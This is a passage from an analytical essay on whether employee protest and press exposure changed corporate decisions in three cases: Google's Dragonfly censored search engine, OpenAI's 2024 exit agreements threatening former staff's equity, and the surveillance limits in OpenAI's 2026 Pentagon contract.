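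Dragonfly's engineers obtained large sets of these queries, and at least one engineer got a key to the interface for collecting more. They looked at the websites that Google would normally return for a sample of the queries, then used a tool called BeaconTower to check whether the Great Firewall blocked them. They built a list of thousands of banned sites this way and programmed Dragonfly to drop them from its results. The queries also showed what people in mainland China tended to search for, which the engineers needed to know to make the results useful.

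Google's rules required its privacy staff to review any such analysis of people's searches. They knew nothing about it until 8 August 2018, when The Intercept's *Inside Google’s Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018) described the use of 265.com. They were "really pissed", one source said, and confronted the executives in charge. After a series of discussions, the engineers learned that they could no longer use the data.

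They had to work instead with Chinese-language queries from people in countries such as Malaysia and the United States, a poor substitute because people abroad search for different things. According to the first report on Dragonfly, a launch depended on approval from the Chinese government and confidence inside Google that the app would be better than Baidu. Without searches from the mainland, Google probably could not reach that confidence. "The 265 data was integral to Dragonfly," one source said, and its loss "has stopped progress". Google then moved several groups of engineers to projects for India, Indonesia, Russia, the Middle East and Brazil.

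A petition works differently. Its signers ask executives to change their minds, and the executives can carry on regardless, as Google's did in August. The privacy team had a recognised right to review the use of search data, Dragonfly's managers had bypassed the team, and the project could not easily do without the data. The team therefore didn't have to persuade anyone that censorship was wrong. The nearest parallel in the Maven affair is the nine engineers who refused to build the air gap. But Google could have found other engineers, whereas it had no other large supply of searches from mainland China, as far as anyone has reported.

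It is less clear how much power the privacy team had. ITPro's *Google's secret Project Dragonfly finally 'terminated'* reports that the team forbade the engineers to use the data, but The Intercept, ITPro's source, did not report who gave the order. Executives who had sidelined a privacy review in 2017 could presumably have tried to overrule one in 2018. The most likely reason they did not is that the misuse of the data was now public, Congress was asking questions, and another attempt to shut out the privacy staff would probably have leaked within days. If so, the press both told the team what had happened and made it risky for executives to ignore the team.

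Kumi Naidoo, Amnesty's secretary general, found it worrying that Google might have shelved Dragonfly over "discrepancies over internal process, rather than over human rights concerns". Managers could answer an objection to procedure by trying again and following the procedure properly, though it is hard to imagine the privacy staff approving this use of the data.

### An ending without an announcement

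On 11 December 2018 Pichai told the House Judiciary Committee, "Right now, there are no plans to launch search in China," according to Reuters' *Google has 'no plans' to launch Chinese search engine*. He admitted that more than 100 people had worked on the project at one point, though people from the project put the number closer to 300. When a congressman asked him to rule out a tool for surveillance and censorship in China, he declined to, saying it was "ideal to explore possibilities", according to The Intercept (2018).

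A few days later Caesar Sengupta, one of the executives leading Dragonfly, told the team in a confidential message that Google had no plans to launch it and would assign team members to other parts of its budget. People familiar with the project said staff could finish their current work first.

Employees elsewhere in the company did not trust this and started watching Dragonfly's code. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that they had found about 500 changes to it in December and more than 400 in January and February together. About 100 people were still on the project's budget. Google called the suggestion that work was continuing "wholly inaccurate speculation", according to TechSpot (2019).

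The figures fit Google's explanation fairly well. Since August 2017, the code had changed between 150 and 500 times a month. December was at the top of that range, and January and February, at a little over 200 changes each, were near the bottom. We would expect this burst and decline if people were finishing off their work, but 200 changes a month is still a lot for a dead project. Sources who knew Dragonfly conceded that the changes might be leftovers, and one still believed the project was dead. Colin McMillen, an engineer who resigned in February 2019 partly over Dragonfly, expected Google to try again "in a year or two with a different code name or approach."

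The first public statement that the project had ended came on 16 July 2019, when Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs, whether the company had abandoned Dragonfly. Bhatia replied, "Yes, we have terminated that" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). "Terminated" was a stronger word than Google had used before, but a spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that nothing had changed and pointed to a statement from March (*A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated” The*). Asked whether the word meant that Google would never launch a censored search app in China, the spokesperson repeated that it had no plans to. Google had at least published a pledge about weapons after Maven, but it ended Dragonfly without adopting any rule against starting a similar project.

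### Pressure, Beijing or Washington?

Dragonfly may have stalled before the leak in August, in which case neither the press nor the staff caused it to stall. In his message, Sengupta reminded the team that "back in July" managers had told them that "we did not feel we could make much progress right now", and that many people had since moved to other work. The timing of the reassignments, which came by December, would otherwise suggest that the protest had worked.

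Sengupta was writing after four months of bad publicity, when it suited Google to say that the project had been winding down anyway. The transcript of 18 July only partly supports his account. Gomes warned the team not to rely on the timetable and asked for patience, but he also urged them to reach their destination "as soon as possible". In October, sources said that engineers were still developing the search engine on instructions from management. In July Google was probably waiting for an opportunity and meant to be ready when it came, but by December it had stopped preparing for one.

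Google was waiting for Beijing's approval. Managers told staff that the main barrier to a launch was the trade war between the United States and China, which had slowed their talks with Chinese officials. Oman Observer's *Google plans censored version of search engine in China*, a Reuters story from the week of the leak, quotes an unnamed Chinese official as saying that the project had no approval and was "very unlikely" to become available that year. Google was not planning to launch that year either, since Gomes's six to nine months from July 2018 ran to between January and April 2019, so the official's statement is not strong evidence that Dragonfly was doomed from the start. Beaumont told the team in July that, trade talks aside, he was fairly confident of "a positive consensus across government entities", but he had a project to promote and no Chinese official confirmed his claim. MediaPost's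 *Reuters Reports Google's Return To China With Censored Engine Is False* (2018) relays a denial in a state-owned newspaper that Google was coming back at all.

The lack of approval explains why Google did not launch, but it explains less well why Google stopped preparing to, because the company had already worked for more than a year without approval. If managers lost patience as the trade war dragged on, that could explain a pause, since a company expecting a long wait might store the code and reassign its engineers. Gomes himself had talked about freezing part of the work. But impatience does not explain the loss of the 265.com data, which a company hoping to launch eventually would have wanted to keep using.

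Politics in Washington may have mattered more than opposition from staff. The vice president wanted the project stopped, Google had critics in both parties, and Congress was also questioning the company about data leaks and political bias. Hostility to American companies working in China continued. At the 2019 hearing, Hawley quoted the most senior US general as saying that intellectual property from companies doing business there would find its way to the Chinese military. But Google stayed in China until 2010 despite very harsh criticism from Congress in 2006. That case is only a rough guide, because US-China relations were much worse by 2018.

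Political pressure is an alternative to employee protest as an explanation, but hardly to press exposure, because Pence and the senators could not have attacked a project they had never heard of. Protests by the rights groups and most of the employees, and the privacy team's complaint about 265.com, also depended on the press reports. The best available comparison is Zunger's experience in 2017, when Google's privacy staff raised serious objections in secret and managers went around them. In 2018, after newspapers had reported on the project, privacy staff objected again and the engineers lost their data. The disputes differed, since the second concerned a clear breach of company rules, but the difference in outcome is what we would expect if publicity gave the staff their leverage.

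Press exposure very probably helped end the work on Dragonfly, and the privacy team's objection probably did too. The evidence that the petitions and resignations helped is weaker. The August letter did not ask for cancellation, and the teams had lost their data and begun to break up within weeks of the November letter, if not before it. Harding (2019), in *Google Has 'Terminated' Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*, thought that employees and public opinion had "strongly nudged" the decision. Amnesty International credited hundreds of Google employees, along with the rights groups and thousands of other campaigners. Neither offered evidence from inside the company, and Amnesty was partly praising its own campaign.

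All of this is less certain than the equivalent judgement about Maven. Pichai, Gomes and Sengupta are not known to have said anything like Diane Greene's reported remark about the Maven backlash. Beaumont came closest when, according to two sources, he told colleagues he feared the leak had ruined the chance of a launch in the short term, but this was a prediction made before the project stopped. The account of the 265.com dispute rests on a few anonymous sources speaking to a single outlet, which had broken the Dragonfly story and had an interest in showing that its reporting had an effect. Later articles, such as ITPro's, repeat the account without new evidence.

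The Pentagon would probably have kept Google on Maven if the company had been willing. Dragonfly, however, needed Beijing's approval, and Google could not have launched it in 2018 even if every employee had supported it. At most, the pressure made Google unwilling to launch if Beijing agreed. There is no report that Beijing ever did, so Google never had to choose between its staff and the Chinese market.

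## Why did OpenAI drop its threat to departing employees' equity in 2024?

OpenAI could change the papers it gave to departing employees without anyone else's approval. On 17 May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that leavers could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised the next day, and by 23 May OpenAI was releasing most of its former employees from the promise. Altman also said his staff had been fixing the papers for about a month. If that is true, the press may only have sped up a change that was already coming.

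### What leavers had to sign

Like many start-ups, OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, granting them units that carried a share of the company's future profits. A quarter of an employee's units normally vested after a year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Employees tend to assume that vested equity is theirs for good, like salary they have already been paid.

In the short letter that opened its exit papers, OpenAI (2024) told people who resigned to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain" their vested units. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the employment. Companies often ask for one, but they usually offer severance pay in return, whereas OpenAI offered people only the units they had already earned.

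The release also included a nondisparagement agreement, which forbade making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The agreement had no end date, and the word "derogatory" could cover true criticism. A separate paragraph required departing employees to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and immediate family. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it.

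Former employees who signed the release could still lose their equity. If they later broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back the units and sue for damages. The release left them free to give information to government agencies and to exercise rights they could not legally waive, such as organising with colleagues over working conditions, but they gave up any money they might win through an agency's case.

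The letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven. Someone who took two weeks to find a lawyer would still have been within the 60 days, but would have had no valid release to sign unless OpenAI sent a new copy.

The threat to equity came from OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract governing the holding company for employees' equity. The company would cancel all of a departing employee's units if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could add a nondisparagement term even though the clause did not mention one.

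Other clauses gave OpenAI power over people who had signed. It could expel a member and cancel their units if it judged their continued membership "materially adverse" to its interests. It could buy out a former employee's stake at fair market value at any time. It also decided who could take part in tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash.

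### Why the threat worked without being carried out

OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity. We would expect this if the threat worked, because a company has no reason to punish people who sign. A second Vox article, published on 22 May, reported that most former employees gave in under pressure.

Departing employees risked losing equity units that could be worth millions of dollars. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) noted that a February 2024 deal letting employees sell their stakes valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees could not easily protect themselves by selling before they resigned, since they needed OpenAI's consent to transfer units and had to wait for the next tender offer. They could find out whether the company would carry out its threat only by refusing its terms and putting their equity at risk.

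OpenAI also rushed departing employees to sign. When one asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". The secrecy clause prevented people who had signed from warning those who left after them.

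Not everyone who signed a non-disparagement agreement felt that their equity was under threat. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed one. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to head research at METR, which evaluates AI models, replied that she had signed but was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. She had assumed that the agreement allowed reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, confidentiality agreements and the informal power of AI companies did more to discourage criticism. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, thought that some people might not even have noticed the non-disparagement clause. It is therefore hard to say how much criticism the threat prevented, even if it was very effective at getting people to sign.

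### From a refusal to a release

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes him as having lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the release.

A LessWrong user called simeon_c then suggested that AI safety funders should reward Kokotajlo for it. Kokotajlo answered that the equity he had given up would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he had wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", although he didn't yet know what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was still under the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

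The others in the discussion did not know how OpenAI's exit papers worked. One thought Kokotajlo must have lost unvested equity, which people forfeit simply by leaving. Another guessed correctly that cashing out vested equity depended on signing something, but was "really not confident".

On 14 May Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company. They had jointly led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote only "I resigned", and outsiders speculated about why neither man would say more. On the morning of 17 May Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Piper published her article the same day, saying that former employees so rarely spoke because of the exit papers.

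OpenAI did not reply to her in time for publication, but a spokesperson later told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

On the Saturday, Altman went further, admitting in a post reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He added that the team had been fixing the standard paperwork "over the past month or so" and that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him.

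Vox's second article, on Wednesday 22 May, reproduced exit papers and parts of the holding company's contract, with executives' signatures. At a regular staff meeting that day, Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap answered questions about the agreements. By that evening, OpenAI had announced that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from them, and on Thursday it wrote to those former employees.

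### What OpenAI conceded

In its message of 23 May, OpenAI said that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). This covered Kokotajlo, who had written of the equity he "gave up". OpenAI may have been right that it had never cancelled any, because he resigned in April and his 60 days could not have run out before 31 May.

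OpenAI's release from nondisparagement excluded mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Piper, commenting on the LessWrong post, wrote that Sutskever had such an agreement and that the former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic, a rival AI company, probably did too. If she was right, the exception covered few people, but some of them knew more about OpenAI's leadership than almost anyone else.

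| Term in OpenAI's papers | Position after 23 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Leavers lose vested units unless they sign a release | OpenAI promised not to cancel them |
| Leavers may never disparage OpenAI | Gone from the standard papers; OpenAI released former staff, except those with mutual agreements |
| Leavers must keep the agreement's terms secret | Some emails waived the whole agreement, others only parts of it |
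| OpenAI chooses who may sell equity in tender offers | A spokesperson expected former staff to remain eligible, but made no firm promise |
| OpenAI may buy out a former employee's stake | The public statement did not mention this power |
| Staff must keep the company's confidential information secret | Unchanged |

Few people said publicly that OpenAI had released them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had found only five by the time it was published, and suggested that the emails had probably not gone to everyone. Piper disagreed, because about half a dozen former employees she already knew had told her they were free, and she saw no sign that OpenAI had picked them out for special treatment. People who had left before 2019 did not always get an email, but they could get a release by writing to the company. One former employee had kept quiet because his email freed him to criticise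 OpenAI but not to mention that he had ever promised not to, and he had to ask for permission to do so.

The emails may not have been legally binding. In some, OpenAI wrote only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, and the release required any amendment to be in a document signed by the parties. Still, suing a critic under the old terms would have been very embarrassing for OpenAI, which had just apologised in public.

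OpenAI fully reversed its policy of requiring departing employees to agree to silence to keep their equity. It had imposed those terms for years and defended them to individual employees. But it gave up at most part of its wider power over former employees' equity. They still needed the company's cooperation to sell, and although OpenAI made promises about how it would use its discretion, it kept that discretion.

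### How much did the executives know?

Altman signed the holding company's contract on 10 April 2023, a little over a year before he said he had not known what was happening. Vox asked how the clauses could have ended up in the contract without his knowledge, but OpenAI did not answer directly. Many readers took the signature as proof that he had lied.

Altman's signature on the contract is only weak evidence that he knew about the threat. The contract runs to more than 50 pages, and the clause on releases is in the middle of a dense section on vesting. A chief executive who knew about the threat would have signed it, but so might one who trusted his lawyers and skimmed. Altman's denial was also about the exit papers, and the clause he signed did not say that the release would include a nondisparagement agreement. But the power to cancel employees' vested equity was unusual and important,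 which makes it harder to believe that nobody had ever pointed it out to him.

The documents are more damaging to Kwon. His name, as general counsel, is on the short letter that told departing employees to sign or lose their units, in a sentence plain enough that any careful reader would have noticed it. In a message to employees leaked to Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". He took the blame for not catching it sooner. But "catch" is an odd word for a provision that the company's own representatives had been quoting to departing employees in emails. Perhaps he meant that senior managers had only recently realised how the separate documents worked together.

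Whether Altman knew about the threat matters a great deal for judging his honesty, but less for explaining why OpenAI changed course. If he knew, he tolerated it until Vox wrote about it. If he didn't, years of private complaints and signatures had not brought it to his attention, and he had to learn of it from his own team or the press.

### Was a fix already under way?

The only other serious explanation is that OpenAI was already rewriting the exit papers. Altman said this publicly and Kwon repeated it to staff, but as executives of the same company they are not independent sources, and both had an obvious reason to say it. OpenAI does not seem to have published a draft, an email or a dated instruction that would confirm it.

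The spokesperson's reply to Piper on 17 May counts against the claim that OpenAI had already spent a month removing the threat. If it had, the natural answer to a question about a change of policy was that one was in progress, which would have made the company look better. The spokesperson may not have known, since the legal team could have been working quietly, but Altman gave that explanation a day later.

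Events earlier in 2024 also suggest that any fix might not have helped departing employees much. One former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said that, without a signature, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would own his units but have no way to sell them. If the team had "caught" a problem by then, it may have been that the first threat was legally weak, and the team may have responded by replacing it with another.

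Kwon estimated that the discovery came in the second half of April, around the time Kokotajlo left. The dates are too vague to prove a connection, but a refusal like his would give a legal department reason to reread its forms. So even if the fix was real, his protest may have prompted it.

Comparing probabilities, as Fairfield and Charman recommend, shows how much depends on Altman's claim. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that if the press caused the change, there was a 50% chance of it coming within a week of the first article. The provision had stood for about five years, or 260 weeks. If OpenAI dropped it for unrelated reasons in a random week, the chance of the change coming in that particular week was about 1 in 260, and the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ (1/260) = 130 in favour of the press. But if the company was already working on a fix that it would have finished at some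 point in the next ten weeks, the chance was 1 in 10 and the ratio is only 5. The timing alone therefore does not settle whether the press caused the change.

Fixing the standard papers, however, would have helped only employees who left later, and there is no sign that OpenAI had been planning to free the hundreds who had already signed. On 18 May, Altman offered to help only those who contacted him. OpenAI began approaching former employees four days later, after critics had called his offer inadequate and Vox had obtained the documents. The claim of an earlier fix therefore explains very little of the larger concession to former employees. OpenAI said in a statement on 22 May, "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", which suggests that the reform had not been proceeding smoothly.

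### Refuser, documents, staff and law

Kokotajlo's refusal made the terms visible. People who signed could not talk about the agreement, so only someone who had refused could easily explain in public what refusing cost. The 85% figure spread widely on social media. But his refusal did not by itself change the company's policy. One person giving up his equity cost OpenAI nothing, and the company did not publicly revise anything in the weeks after he left.

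The forum discussion may have led to Piper's reporting. simeon_c thought she had probably used it for her first hints, found it plausible that it had prompted the article, and asked her to confirm this. Her article does mention what Kokotajlo had "confirmed publicly". But she had also seen the exit agreement itself, so she was not relying only on the forum's guesswork. Whoever showed it to her took a considerable risk, as did the former employees who later supplied hundreds of pages.

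The documents did the most to widen OpenAI's concession. After the first article, OpenAI could still describe the problem as an embarrassing provision it had never used. That became much harder after the second article, which showed the seven-day deadline, the emails refusing more time and the switch to threats about tender offers. The documents also exposed a gap in Altman's assurance that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", since people can own equity and still be unable to sell it.

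Vox published the documents on the same day as the staff meeting and OpenAI's decision to release former employees, so we cannot cleanly separate the effects of the article and the meeting. OpenAI must have known before the article appeared that Vox had the documents, because Vox had asked about them, and it may have decided on the release to soften the story.

The influence of current staff is the hardest to assess. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI, and employees raised the matter with managers after the first article. They are not known to have organised a petition or refused to work. But they had a more direct stake in this dispute than Google's staff had in drones or Chinese censorship, because the same terms would apply to each of them on leaving. Ignoring them would also have shown them that much of their pay was insecure, while rival companies were competing for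 the same researchers.

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees protested, and he arranged a deal that would have taken most of them with him to Microsoft. The board soon reinstated him, partly because his employees could leave together. By threatening their equity, the company risked turning that power against him. There is no direct evidence that he reasoned this way, but it would help explain why he apologised on a Saturday, within about a day of the article.

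OpenAI's legal position was weak, but it had been for years. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people what they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Barnes later received advice that her whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The doubts about enforceability made the terms less valuable to OpenAI and so easier to give up. But when a departing employee challenged them in private with a lawyer's help, the company switched to another threat, which suggests that legal risk alone changed its tactics but not its aims. The whistleblower complaint to the US securities regulator and the "right to warn" letter, which asked AI companies to protect employees who raise safety concerns, both came after the reversal, so neither can have caused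 it.

OpenAI had other bad press that week. The actor Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice in ChatGPT, and Fortune (2024) listed her accusation alongside the exit agreements and the news that OpenAI had not given its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. A company facing several bad stories at once has more reason to resolve one quickly. This may have made the concession faster or more generous, but it does not explain why OpenAI rewrote the exit agreements in particular.

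### Why the cause is clearer than at Google

Google took about three months to give up Maven after the first press reports, and Dragonfly faded over most of a year. Many other events in those months could have influenced Google. OpenAI made its first promise within hours of Piper's article and its main concession within five days, so there was far less time for a trade war, a change of strategy or a lost sale to affect its decision.

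The written record is also better than in the case against Google over Maven, which depends partly on what three anonymous people remembered Diane Greene saying at a meeting. Anyone could read OpenAI's terms before the reversal and its promises afterward, and see that the company had withdrawn the terms the press had exposed but much less of the rest. Its powers to buy out departing employees and to choose who could sell their units received less attention, and OpenAI made no firm promise to give them up.

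Individual employees objected to the papers in private in the spring of 2024, and OpenAI answered with deadlines and a new threat. After the same objections became public, it apologised. The comparison is fair because the company, the executives and the contracts were the same, and the two responses were only a few weeks or months apart. Similarly, an internal objection to Dragonfly failed in 2017 and another succeeded in 2018, but more had changed at Google in the meantime.

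Press exposure almost certainly caused OpenAI to release its former staff when it did, and very likely caused the promise about equity too, though a possible earlier fix leaves some doubt about the promise. Employee protest mattered mainly through one man's refusal, the former staff who leaked documents, and managers' concern about how current employees would react.

OpenAI also had little to lose by dropping the threat. It had no contract to cancel or product to abandon, and it said it had never collected any money from the threat. It lost a means of keeping former employees quiet, but confidentiality agreements still protected its secrets, and the publicity had already made the nondisparagement clause almost impossible to enforce. Because the loss was small, a few days of pressure were plausibly enough to outweigh it, which makes the cause of the reversal easier to identify. For the same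 reason, the case is poor evidence that similar pressure could make OpenAI give up something it valued more.

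## How far did staff and public pressure move OpenAI in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI's staff and customers objected to two decisions that mattered more to its leaders than the wording of exit papers. One was a contract to run OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. After three days of protest the company announced new limits on domestic surveillance, but it kept the contract. The other was a promise by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna to give $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes stricter AI regulation. Brockman stopped after the first $25 million, probably mainly because of employees. It is harder to tell whose objections led to the surveillance limits, because employees, customers and outside critics all objected in the same few days.

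### The terms that Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought to put the companies' models on classified networks under terms that allowed their use for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic would not sign unless the contract banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

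On 27 February the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened to shut it out of government work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the designation formal in March. Later that month, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a federal court declared the Pentagon's measures unlawful and suspended them. A judge overturned the designation in August.

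OpenAI made its own deal for classified use within hours of the announcement about Anthropic. The deal looked like a betrayal because Sam Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, complained that the AI companies could have stood together but had let the government play them off against each other (Nolan 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

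OpenAI defended itself the next day in a blog post, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said that it had wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies, and had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. The post listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also claimed that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. But the extracts it published allowed the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the kind of permission Anthropic had refused to give without exceptions.

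### A weekend of protest

Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Townhall reports almost 500 signatories from OpenAI and Google combined, though this total does not show how strong the opposition was at either company. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X that he personally did not think "this deal was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people viewed the post. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and explain it to worried employees.

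Customers objected too. Uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions, and Anthropic's assistant Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store chart for the first time. The chart measures the boycott imperfectly, because many people may have downloaded Claude without giving up ChatGPT. Even so, OpenAI's managers could see a rival gaining from the dispute each day.

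On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees in an internal post that OpenAI was adding new language to the contract. He admitted that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He then shared the post on X.

Some of the best-known protests came after Altman had announced the change, so they cannot have caused it. Demonstrators displayed killer robots in front of Capitol Hill on 6 March, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal on 7 March. Both events show that the change did not satisfy everyone.

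### What the new clauses changed

The original contract said that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". This left a large gap, because the ban might not apply to information that was already for sale. American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from data brokers, which can include people's phone locations, web browsing and finances. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that if an agency bought huge amounts of this data and had AI analyse it, this could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law.

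Before AI, the volume of such data gave people some protection, because an agency could buy the movements of a million phones but had too few analysts to study each one. A language model could go through the records and write a profile of every owner. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, seems to have had something like this in mind when he said that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. According to TechRadar, he added that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

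OpenAI's new language has two sentences. The first bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", in keeping with the Constitution and surveillance law. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Terms announced on 2 March |
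|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring with it |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Intelligence activities allowed within existing law | No service to agencies such as the NSA without further agreement |
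| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control | No change |

The exclusion of intelligence agencies could matter as much as the clause on bought data, because those agencies have the most obvious use for such data. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, named the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency among those that could not use its services. But the exclusion does not appear in the two sentences that OpenAI published, and the company says only that the Pentagon "affirmed" it.

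OpenAI has also described the exclusion in two ways. On its website it said that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", but Altman wrote that it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract". A modification sounds easier to get, and the public might never hear of one.

The exclusion also doesn't cover every part of the Pentagon that handles secret data. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who resigned over Dragonfly in 2018, now investigates government contracts. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, he reports that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced the new limits. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to lead it and the NSA at the same time.

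The new terms left the limits on autonomous weapons unchanged. The contract still bars the system from independently directing them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban partly depends on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI says later changes would not loosen the limits because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text supports this best for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but it gives no date for "Department policy" in general. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, and that its models will run only in the cloud. The cloud-only limit is a stronger safeguard than the wording on human control, at least for weapons that must work without a connection.

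### Is the new language binding?

On 3 March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the new wording but had not formally signed it. The signature matters because a federal contract normally changes only when an official authorized to bind the government approves the modification. OpenAI does not seem to have published a signed version since.

Contract papers released in September do not settle the matter. The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the four companies' deals. The pages include an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February, in which the government blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight". The Intercept mentions no amendment from March. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, told the outlet that the company's restrictions were "reflected in our signed agreement", but he listed only the three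 red lines from before the protest and did not mention bought data or the intelligence agencies.

The Intercept's account doesn't mention a March amendment, but this is only weak evidence that nobody signed one, since even the government was unsure what it had released. One document included a clause for a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would rarely turn down a military user's request. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft and that OpenAI had rejected the clause.

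OpenAI probably did sign something close to what it announced. Altman had publicly committed himself to the wording, the Pentagon had endorsed it, and a leak showing that they never completed the amendment would embarrass both. But outsiders have to take this on trust. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, argued that OpenAI had not shown enough of the contract to verify its claims, according to the San Antonio Observer. Carson is not neutral, since he now leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, but the two sentences OpenAI disclosed are only a small part of the contract.

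Lawyers could also disagree about what the two sentences forbid. The opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", might simply explain why the ban exists, or it might limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the first sentence would add little. The second sentence makes the narrower reading harder to defend, because the Pentagon agreed not to use bought data to track Americans even though buying data is generally legal.

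The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave more room for interpretation. An analyst who asked the system to track a particular American would plainly break the rule. It is less clear whether an analyst would break it by searching for foreign agents in a purchased database full of Americans' data, because the Pentagon could call the monitoring of everyone else incidental. The sentences also protect only "U.S. persons and nationals", which excludes many foreigners living in or visiting the country.

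Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new language "a significant improvement" on surveillance. He added that it did not deal with autonomous weapons and did not claim to. Other legal experts questioned whether anyone could enforce it.

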